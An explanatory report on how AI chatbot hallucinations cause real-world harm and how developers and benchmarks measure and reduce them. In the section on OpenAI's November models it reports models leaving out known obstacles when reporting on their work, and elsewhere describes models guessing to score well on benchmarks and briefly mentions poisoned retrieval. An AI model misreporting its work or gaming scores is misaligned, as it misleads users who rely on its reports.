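# The real-world harms of AI-generated misinformation and the limits of developers' own fixes

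## How does a chatbot's error become a harm?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI; its rivals include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and that builds its answers from those predictions. Search engines also use language models. A Google search often opens with an AI Overview, a short model-written summary above the usual list of links.

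Language models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, attributes hallucinations to the way models pick probable words, which do not always form true sentences. Many chatbots now use retrieval, meaning they search the web or a database and answer from what they find. Shao writes that retrieval improves accuracy but does not eliminate the problem. Developers report progress; in August 2025, for example, OpenAI called its GPT-5 model "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier ones. The practical value of that progress depends in part on how many people rely on chatbots' answers, and for what.

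*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. About half (49%) said they use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, though Pew worded the question a little differently. The most common purpose is searching for information, at 42% of all adults. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. One in five adults asks them for medical advice, the same share asks about diet and fitness, and one in ten uses them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

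A smaller share, 13% in the February survey, said they get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in another Pew survey, from August, 15% said they get news this way at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and a further 20% said they do so rarely. Pew asked different questions in the February and August surveys, so the difference between 13% and 15% does not show a trend. Even fewer adults, 8%, were asking chatbots about the 2026 US elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

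These figures leave out people who see AI answers without looking for them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, a larger share than use chatbots. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by August, 77% were coming across them at least sometimes. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. Google says that AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, a figure Andrew Friedman cites in *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

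### Errors, forgeries and planted falsehoods

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is a narrower term for false content that somebody spreads to deceive people. A chatbot can add to either, and the way it does so matters.

In the simplest case, a chatbot makes an error that nobody wanted. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and the dispute ended in a legal ruling in 2024. The airline had nothing to gain from the mistake, and the customer had asked in good faith.

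Chatbots can also cause harm by producing false content on request. Somebody asks for a fake news report or a hundred invented product reviews, then passes them off as real. Here the user knows the text is false, and the people deceived are those who read it later. Making the chatbot more accurate would not prevent this, and may well make its forgeries more convincing.

Some chatbot errors are planted deliberately. Someone publishes false claims where a model is likely to pick them up, either in its training text or in the pages it retrieves, and the chatbot repeats them to people who may never see the original. Shao counts this "poisoned retrieval" among the known weaknesses of systems that search before they answer. The tactic is most likely to work in a data void, a subject with so few reliable sources that poor ones dominate the search results. Users see no difference between a planted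 falsehood and an accidental error, even though the planted one is disinformation whose author is hidden.

The distinctions are less clear in practice. In February 2025, a Google AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The model did not invent the false claim but repeated it faithfully from a source whose writer had meant it as a joke.

The main concern here is honest errors and planted falsehoods. In both, a person asks a real question, gets a false answer and has no part in the deception. These are also the cases where a developer's claim of better accuracy should matter to the person asking.

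### From a wrong answer to a loss

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when voter registration closes in her state, and it gives her the date for the previous election. The answer looks normal, so she puts the date in her calendar, tries to register that week and finds that she is too late. *AI and Elections*, a 2026 study by States United, an American group that works on elections, lists missed deadlines like hers alongside incomplete applications and trips to the wrong polling place.

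Her bad luck needed several things to go wrong in turn, and any of them might have gone right. The chatbot might have had the correct date. She might have checked it on the state's website, or never got round to registering whatever the date was. The loss at the end might have been small, if her state also lets people register on election day. Multiplying the steps together gives a rough measure of the harm from all such answers:

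**expected harm = N × e × u × a × s**

- **N** is the number of answers, over some period, to questions where a mistake could matter.
- **e** is the error rate, here the share of those answers (whole answers, not single claims) that are wrong.
- **u** is the share of wrong answers that the user does not notice are wrong.
- **a** is the share of those unnoticed errors that the user acts on.
- **s** is the average loss when someone does act, in money, in days of illness or in whatever unit suits the case.

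Each share is a fraction of what remains after the previous step, so the formula is true by definition. The middle terms, u and a, together describe uptake, which means a user's believing or acting on what a chatbot says. A developer's announcement that a new model makes fewer mistakes is a claim about e. The other four terms depend on how many people ask, what they ask about, how carefully they read and what is at stake for them.

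All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose chatbots give 100 million consequential answers a week, and 10% of them, or 10 million, are wrong. Users miss 80% of the errors, or 8 million, and act on a tenth of those, which leads to 800,000 harmful acts a week. If developers cut the error rate by 60%, to 4%, and nothing else changes, harmful acts also fall by 60%, to 320,000. If use then grows to 2.5 times its old level, the total returns to 800,000.

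| Invented case | N per week | e | u | a | Harmful acts per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 10% | 80% | 10% | 800,000 |
| Errors cut by 60% | 100 million | 4% | 80% | 10% | 320,000 |
| Use also grows 2.5 times | 250 million | 4% | 80% | 10% | 800,000 |
| Users also notice fewer errors | 250 million | 4% | 95% | 10% | 950,000 |
| Users also act more often | 250 million | 4% | 95% | 15% | 1,425,000 |

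If developers remove a fraction c of errors, total harm still falls as long as the product of the other four terms grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − c). The break-even factor is 2.5 for a 60% cut in errors and ten for a 90% cut.

Growth of 2.5 times is roughly realistic. Dataconomy (2025), a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 800 million that October. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion for September 2026 is 2.4 times the March figure, after eighteen months, but it is the company's "collective" count and may include more products than the earlier figures. Growth has also slowed, to about 50% over the last eleven months or so. User counts are only an indirect measure of N, which is the number of answers. OpenAI also reported, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, that use of its search function had nearly tripled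 in a year.

The last two rows of the table concern trust. Someone who catches a chatbot in a mistake every few days has a reason to keep checking, but someone who has not caught one in months may stop and miss the next error. Trust may be rising: the newsletter Plainspoke (2026) reports from Pew's August survey that 58% of people who have seen AI search summaries trust them at least some, up from 53%. How much more harm this could cause depends on the starting value of u. If u starts at 80%, it can rise only to 100%, which adds a quarter to the harm. Where users now catch most errors, and u is perhaps 40%, the same loss of vigilance could more than double the harm.

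Lower error rates may themselves increase chatbot use. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people who do not use chatbots why not, 45% gave distrust of the accuracy as a major reason. If the answers improve and people hear about it, some of these non-users will start using chatbots. OpenAI described a similar effect in a statement carried by CTV News when it passed a billion active users in July 2026: "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply."

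The reduction in harm also depends on which errors are fixed. In the earlier example, users notice 2 million of the 10 million wrong answers. If the obvious errors are the easiest to fix, a 60% cut could remove all 2 million of those and only 4 million of the rest. Users would miss all 4 million remaining errors, and harmful acts would fall by half, to 400,000, instead of by 60%, to 320,000.

Averages over different subjects can mislead by more than that. Suppose 95 million of the weekly answers concern small matters, where acting on an error costs $10, and 5 million concern serious ones, where it costs $1,000. At the starting rates, the weekly loss is $47.6 million, of which $40 million comes from the serious questions. If developers reduce errors to 4% on the small matters alone, the overall error rate drops from 10% to 4.3%, but the loss drops by less than a tenth.

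The formula counts gross harm, with no allowance for what people would have done otherwise, so it does not show that the growth of chatbots is bad on balance. In the third row of the table, chatbots give 240 million correct answers a week, up from 90 million at the start, and the risk in any one answer is 60% lower. Some of the new questions would once have gone to unreliable websites or relatives. If those sources were wrong more than 4% of the time, and people believed them as readily, the public is better off even though the harm from chatbots has not fallen. The public is probably worse off if the new questions would have gone to a pharmacist or an election office.

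An answer can also do damage without containing an error, so counting only false statements can miss harmful replies. States United found replies about voter registration that were factually accurate but never directed the voter to the official site where registration takes place.

### Harm without a single victim

The formula suits the Air Canada case well because that case involved one customer, one decision and one sum of money. With some care, it also covers people who never asked the question. Shao cites research on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which inserted made-up passages into transcripts of medical conversations. If a doctor relies on such a transcript, the doctor acts on the error but the patient may suffer, so s has to include the patient's loss.

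The calculation does much worse with damage to shared knowledge. If a chatbot gives a million people the same false account of how a war began, hardly any of them will act on it, so a is close to zero and so is the calculated harm. But they now share a false belief, and some will repeat it in classrooms, in articles and on pages that other models later retrieve. Shao therefore separates the individual user from the groups in which a falsehood spreads and from the institutions, such as the press, whose credibility is at stake. Only the individual level fits easily into a sum over separate answers.

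Part of the difficulty is that many people can receive the same error. If a thousand voters each get a different detail wrong, they will mostly suffer private inconveniences, but if a thousand voters in one small town all get the same wrong polling day, the error could change who wins the council seat. N and e are identical in both cases, so the formula gives the same result unless someone manually includes the lost election in s.

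The formula also leaves out the harm done by errors that users notice. Users lose at least the time they spend checking. A reader who has caught a chatbot in several mistakes about an election won't be misled by them, but may begin to distrust its correct answers too, along with the newspapers it cited for them.

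## How do developers make chatbots more accurate, and how much have they gained?

Developers working on accuracy try to lower e, the error rate in the formula above. How far they can lower it, and for which questions, depends on what causes the errors.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and make fewer false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining creates errors and that the usual way of testing models then discourages developers from removing those errors. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

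When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. The correct date is in autumn. Language models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn one from a document that states it. Einstein's birthday appears in a great many documents, and models rarely get it wrong, but a less famous person's might appear in a single obituary.

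Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on errors from this. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The calculation uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of further draws will be items that the sample doesn't contain. About one birthday question in five will therefore be about someone whose birthday wasn't in the training data, and a guess will almost always fail because 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

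The birthday limit follows from a broader result, which compares producing true statements with recognising them. Take an equal mixture of valid statements and plausible false ones, and sort it using the model's own probabilities, so that every statement above a certain probability counts as valid. Then:

**err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ**

- **err** is the share of the base model's outputs that are false.
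- **m** is the share of the mixture that ends up in the wrong group.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays.
- **δ** measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in real text. Pretraining tends to keep it small.

If a model cannot tell true from false at all on some subject, m is about one half, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100% on that subject. The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real training text contains many, and models repeat some of them, so actual error rates may well be higher.

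This limit applies to base models and doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be useless for most of what people ask. The practical question is how much error post-training can remove while keeping the model useful.

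The remaining errors are probably more common on obscure subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that do not exist, cites a well-established finding that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training data. Models also treat the non-existent concepts much as they treat rare real ones. Medicine and law are full of rare terms, and people often consult a chatbot about them because they lack the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

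### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach the model to say that it does not know Kalai's birthday, which researchers call abstention. But most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average.

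Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30, gets six right and scores 76, so a leaderboard would rank it higher even though it made 24 false statements.

The ranking reverses if wrong answers lose enough points. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a model with probability p of being right earns an average of p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, points by answering. Guessing therefore raises the score only when p is above 75%. At 90% it gains 0.6 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. In the invented example, the cautious model still scores 70 under this rule, and the guessing model drops to 4.

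Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake and state the rule in the question. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50%, three for 75% and nine for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) Some school examinations have worked this way, including older versions of the American SAT. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the change, because a model trained to be cautious may score higher on one specialised hallucination test but lower on all the tests that people watch. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

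The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in today's chatbots comes from scoring. The paper proves what a score-maximising model would do, but it includes no experiment that changes the scoring, retrains a model and counts the errors that disappear. A company can also train its models to be cautious regardless of what the leaderboards reward, and some of OpenAI's own tests now penalise the errors that the leaderboards ignore.

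### What the main methods can correct

Retrieval is the most direct way to reduce errors about rare facts, and citations let readers check the pages behind an answer. WebGPT, an early version built by OpenAI researchers in 2021, searched the web, collected passages and cited them in its answers. Retrieval also supplies facts more recent than the training data, such as this year's registration deadline. It cannot make up for a bad source, as the story about the bee-powered computers showed, and it helps little in a data void.

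Searches also fail, and a chatbot may then answer from memory without telling the user. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a task that normally requires a search, but with the search tool switched off. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on testing the model, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the missing tool one-tenth as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at their highest reasoning setting.

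Another method trains the chatbot on judgements of its answers. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Another language model can replace the human judges. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Such errors were a conspicuous weakness in 2021, when TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, found that larger models tended to answer less truthfully than smaller ones.

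This training can only be as good as the judges. People often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the reward model learns this preference. A plausible but invented answer can then score higher than admitting ignorance, and using a language model as the judge makes the problem worse. Post-training is also a risky way to add missing knowledge. In one experiment that Kalai and colleagues describe, training a model on new information lowered its hallucination rate at first but later raised it.

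Developers can also train a model to abstain or express doubt, because its internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is right. Inconsistent answers to a repeated question are a cruder signal. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave differing answers when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. Developers can reward a model for abstaining or expressing doubt when its answers vary like this. This method works much less well against misconceptions that are common in the training text, since the model will repeat them consistently. Post-training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable signal. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned to its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less well afterwards.

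Abstention also withholds correct answers. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer to each of 100 questions and would get 60 of them right. With a 75% confidence threshold, it would decline all 100, preventing 40 errors but withholding 60 correct answers. That is probably worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but for film trivia most users would rather have the guess.

Some errors are not caused by missing facts. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. Language models process text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so they have no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. OpenAI's reasoning models work in a similar way, and OpenAI writes that training teaches them to try different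 strategies and recognise their mistakes. Longer reasoning helps when a model already has the information it needs to work out the answer. It cannot supply a fact missing from the model's training data, such as a person's birthday, although a reasoning model with a search tool can look it up.

The last method is to treat sensitive subjects separately, with extra training, separate tests or fixed rules such as always sending voters to their election office. Even a modest fall in errors can matter a great deal on these subjects because each error does so much harm. Health is the best-documented case. OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to the kinds of questions clinicians ask against a list of criteria and adjusts the score for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5 a score of 46.2 out of 100, GPT-5.1 39.6, GPT-5.5 51.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol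 60.5. GPT-6 Astra later reached 64.7. On the original HealthBench, though, scores rose only 0.6 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, from 57.7 to 58.3. OpenAI thinks scores on the older test are close to the highest that its noise allows. Both tests reward more than factual accuracy, so their scores can't be converted into error rates.

Special handling also depends on the chatbot recognising the subject. A request for a grapefruit salad recipe is usually a cookery question, but it becomes a medical one if the person takes certain statins, because grapefruit interferes with these cholesterol-lowering drugs.

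### What OpenAI has reported since GPT-5

The figures that follow are OpenAI's own measurements of its models, and other companies' chatbots may have improved faster or more slowly. The clearest come from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI took prompts from real ChatGPT use, let each model browse the web, and counted the errors in the answers.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
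|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, standard | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The share of answers with a major error was 78% lower for GPT-5 with reasoning than for o3. The number of correct claims per answer barely changed, so the improvement did not come from saying much less. Major errors in the standard version of GPT-5 fell by 44% from GPT-4o's level, but this is weaker evidence of progress because its answers also contained fewer correct claims, and shorter answers have fewer chances to go wrong.

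All four models in the table could browse, so retrieval alone does not explain the differences between them. Even with browsing, the standard GPT-5 made a major error in more than one answer in nine. Reasoning does not explain everything either, since o3 reasoned before answering and still made major errors slightly more often than GPT-4o, which did not reason first. Something else in GPT-5's training must have helped.

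Smaller errors remained common. If the percentages apply to all claims pooled together, GPT-5 with reasoning made roughly one wrong claim for every three answers, though only about one answer in 21 contained a major error.

Progress after that was uneven. Aigazine reported that on a later OpenAI test, GPT-5 with reasoning made a major error in 7.3% of answers, GPT-5.1 in 8.8% and GPT-5.2 in 5.8%. OpenAI's headline comparison, as reported by AINews, was that GPT-5.2 gave answers with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2's rate of major errors was about a fifth lower than GPT-5's.

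These error rates can be safely compared only within a single test. In the same reports, GPT-5 with reasoning had a major error in 4.8% of answers on the first test and 7.3% on the second, while its share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. Both tests used nominally the same model, so the prompts or the grading must have changed.

In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT and announced "significant improvements in factuality across the board", as The Verge's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less* (2026) reported. Three months later that model was the baseline for the next announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update, compares GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of two models, Sol and the smaller Luna, on three sets of prompts:

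- **Factuality-heavy prompts** are representative of ChatGPT conversations that turn on facts.
- **User-flagged failures** are conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error.
- **High-stakes prompts** are difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

A language model acting as a grader searched the web and marked factual errors in the answers. OpenAI calculated the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. Luna cut them by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets. The prompts are deliberately hard, and OpenAI warns that the rates do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

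The 60% figure is for the new Sol, which OpenAI gave to subscribers on its Plus and Pro plans. People on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan got a different default model, evidently Luna, so their gain on everyday factual questions was probably nearer 30%. By the earlier formula, growth in the other four terms by a combined factor of about 1.4 would cancel out a 30% cut, compared with 2.5 for a 60% cut. However, Luna improved most on the questions where a mistake is likely to do the most harm, the reverse of the invented case in which developers fixed only the trivial errors.

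The measured improvement also depends on which older model is the baseline. A month earlier, OpenAI had compared the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, a more capable model than GPT-5.5 Instant, and found that Sol made only "slightly fewer" factual errors on user-flagged conversations. The two results do not contradict each other, because the August version of Sol and some of the prompts were different. But GPT-5.5 was already well ahead of GPT-5.5 Instant, scoring 51.8 to 38.4 on HealthBench Professional. Part of August's improvement may have come from giving everyday users abilities the stronger model already had.

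In the July test, Sol was also significantly less likely to repeat the error that a user had reported. Errors overall changed only slightly, which suggests that OpenAI had more success with known mistakes than with mistakes in general.

OpenAI also tried to forecast how the July model would behave in ordinary use. It replayed past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the final reply and used another model to label the results. It forecast a 10% drop in replies that concealed the model's uncertainty from the user. That is a small effect, and OpenAI tested many categories of behaviour without correcting for the likelihood that some would change by chance.

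OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the user-flagged conversations and repeated the reported errors significantly less often. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning and, according to OpenAI, account for the vast majority of ChatGPT use. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it had used similar training methods to bring Astra's advances in factuality to two cheaper models.

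The next release may have lost some of these gains. OpenAI's safety report on the November models found that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A user who asks for research may therefore not learn that part of it failed. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that developers who tried GPT-6.2 complained of more hallucinations despite its strong benchmark scores. Launch-day impressions are weak evidence compared with a controlled test, but GPT-5.1 had already shown that a newer model can be less accurate.

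## What do laboratory accuracy scores leave out?

*GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) states that OpenAI's figures for Sol and Luna come from deliberately hard prompts and "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how often errors occur in ordinary use. A 60% fall in errors on such prompts does not imply the same fall in ordinary use. Suppose 5% of users' questions are hard, and a new model cuts the share of wrong answers to them from 40% to 16%. If both models get 2% of the easier questions wrong, the overall error rate falls from 3.9% to 2.7%, a drop of only 31%. If the new model also makes 80% fewer errors on the easier questions, the overall drop is 70%, but a test of only hard prompts would show the same 60% fall in both cases.

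Testers still have a good reason to use hard prompts, because errors on easy ones are so rare that studying them requires checking many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.4% at the usual significance level, a tester must check about 3,000 answers from each model. If hard prompts raise those rates to 40% and 16%, about 50 answers from each are enough. A fixed set of prompts also lets the tester repeat the comparison with each new version.

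But choosing prompts that earlier models got wrong can exaggerate progress. If an old and a new model each fail ten of the same hundred questions, but not the same ten, they are equally accurate. Yet the new model would get everything right on a test built from the old model's failures. OpenAI's set of user-flagged errors carries some of this risk. This bias probably explains little of the August result, because Sol and Luna improved by about as much on prompts representing factual conversations in general.

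### What a hallucination rate counts

Testers calculate "hallucination rate" in several different ways. With web browsing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of its claims but 5.8% of its answers, according to Elite Content Marketer's *AI hallucination statistics*, a marketing site's digest of OpenAI's reports. Both figures can be true because an answer with seven or eight claims has that many chances to contain an error.

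A less obvious calculation comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and their instructions tell them to abstain rather than give a wrong answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct, and "28.0" counts as incorrect. The hallucination rate is then:

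**hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)**

- **i** is the number of incorrect answers.
- **p** is the number of partially correct answers.
- **a** is the number of abstentions.

Correct answers do not appear in the formula. It gives the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or getting part of the way. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Two invented models show how far these measures can diverge:

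| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 45% |
| Wrong | 40% | 3% |
| Abstained | 5% | 52% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 89% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 42% | 6% |
| Net score | 15 | 42 |

Model A gets 40% of the questions wrong, which is less than half its hallucination rate. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model B learned enough to get 85% right, still got 3% wrong and abstained on the other 12%, its hallucination rate would rise from 5% to 20%.

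Kalai and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported that Google's newest model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" on AA-Omniscience. This is a misreading, because the 4.2% is a share of only the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly. Voss reported that Carbon got at least 45% right, so it was wrong on at most about 2.3% of all the questions. The 4.2% is also not an estimate of errors in ordinary use, where questions are mostly easier and the model can search.

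The misreading made Carbon look more error-prone than it was, but it also hid how many questions the model left unanswered. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon's net score cannot be higher than that, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines to answer most questions.

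Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, more than 13 times Carbon's. The better choice of model depends on how serious a mistake would be. The net score deducts one point per error, which suits someone who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. For a 90% confidence threshold, Kalai and colleagues' formula gives a nine-point penalty. Fable would then score about −29 and Carbon at least 24, though Fable might have abstained more often if its instructions had stated this penalty.

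Other benchmarks define the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more. By AA-Omniscience's formula, the rates would be 49% and 96%. Some models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half the questions. The paper recommends that models that abstain also tell people how to find reliable information, which would make abstention more useful to someone asking about a voting deadline.

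Despite these complications, AA-Omniscience is good evidence of progress. When it launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8. A year later the highest score is 67, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models, the scores barely changed. Models also score nearly the same on the published questions as on the secret ones, so they have probably not just memorised the published answers.

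### Long conversations and repeated questions

AA-Omniscience questions each call for a single name, date or number, but people often want an explanation and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer programming. To limit costs, the researchers used only 100 from each of the first three subjects, plus all 200 on programming. In each conversation, a language model playing the user asked two follow-up questions, so the chatbot gave three answers. The chatbots had to cite sources for their factual claims.

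A grader model then opened the cited pages and checked up to five claims per answer. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not support it. For programming, the grader checked whole answers for invented software packages and functions.

| Model | Legal cases (claims) | Research (claims) | Medical guidelines (claims) | Programming (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
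| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Search cut Opus's average rate across the four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus on programming.

Search was much better at preventing false references than false descriptions of real ones. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The existence of a cited paper is therefore only weak evidence that it supports the claim.

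Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose as conversations went on in the subjects that required citations, but fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

These percentages count true claims with the wrong citation as errors, so they are not rates of falsehood. The questions favour obscure details, and the models date from late 2025, several releases ago. HalluHard also shows how much a score depends on the test. Fan and colleagues note that, without search, the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate was as low as about 1% on LongFact, which covers well-documented subjects. GPT-5-thinking, also without search, averaged 65% on HalluHard.

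*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests whether models get easy questions right every time. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The main score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in all.

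OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right but scored 92.4% on the stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna from 74.8% to 25.6%. If Astra's errors had been spread randomly across prompts, it would have scored only about 70% on the stricter measure. Its higher score shows that its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and half from prompts it got right only some of the time.

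Consistent and varying errors have different effects outside the laboratory. A voter who asks a chatbot the same question twice may notice a problem if the answers conflict, but asking again won't reveal a consistent error. A consistent error also reaches everyone who asks, as in the small town whose voters all get the same wrong polling day.

The exam does not measure factual knowledge directly. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, and only about 8% came from accepting a false premise or answering a more familiar version of the question. The researchers chose prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had answered incorrectly. Individual volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, a lower share than Astra did on the full set.

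### Who marks the answers?

All these tests use grader models, which make mistakes. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 agreed with human assessors 75% of the time, according to Elite Content Marketer. HalluHard's grader agreed with two postgraduate students on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. That check covered only ten answers, all on research questions.

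Grading errors can hide real progress. Suppose a new model cuts the share of false claims from 5% to 2%, a fall of 60%, and the grader misses a fifth of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. The measured error rate then drops from 8.75% to 6.5%, a fall of only 26%. A grader can also make a model look better than it is if both learned the same misconception from similar text. Web access should reduce this risk, except where the misconception dominates the search results.

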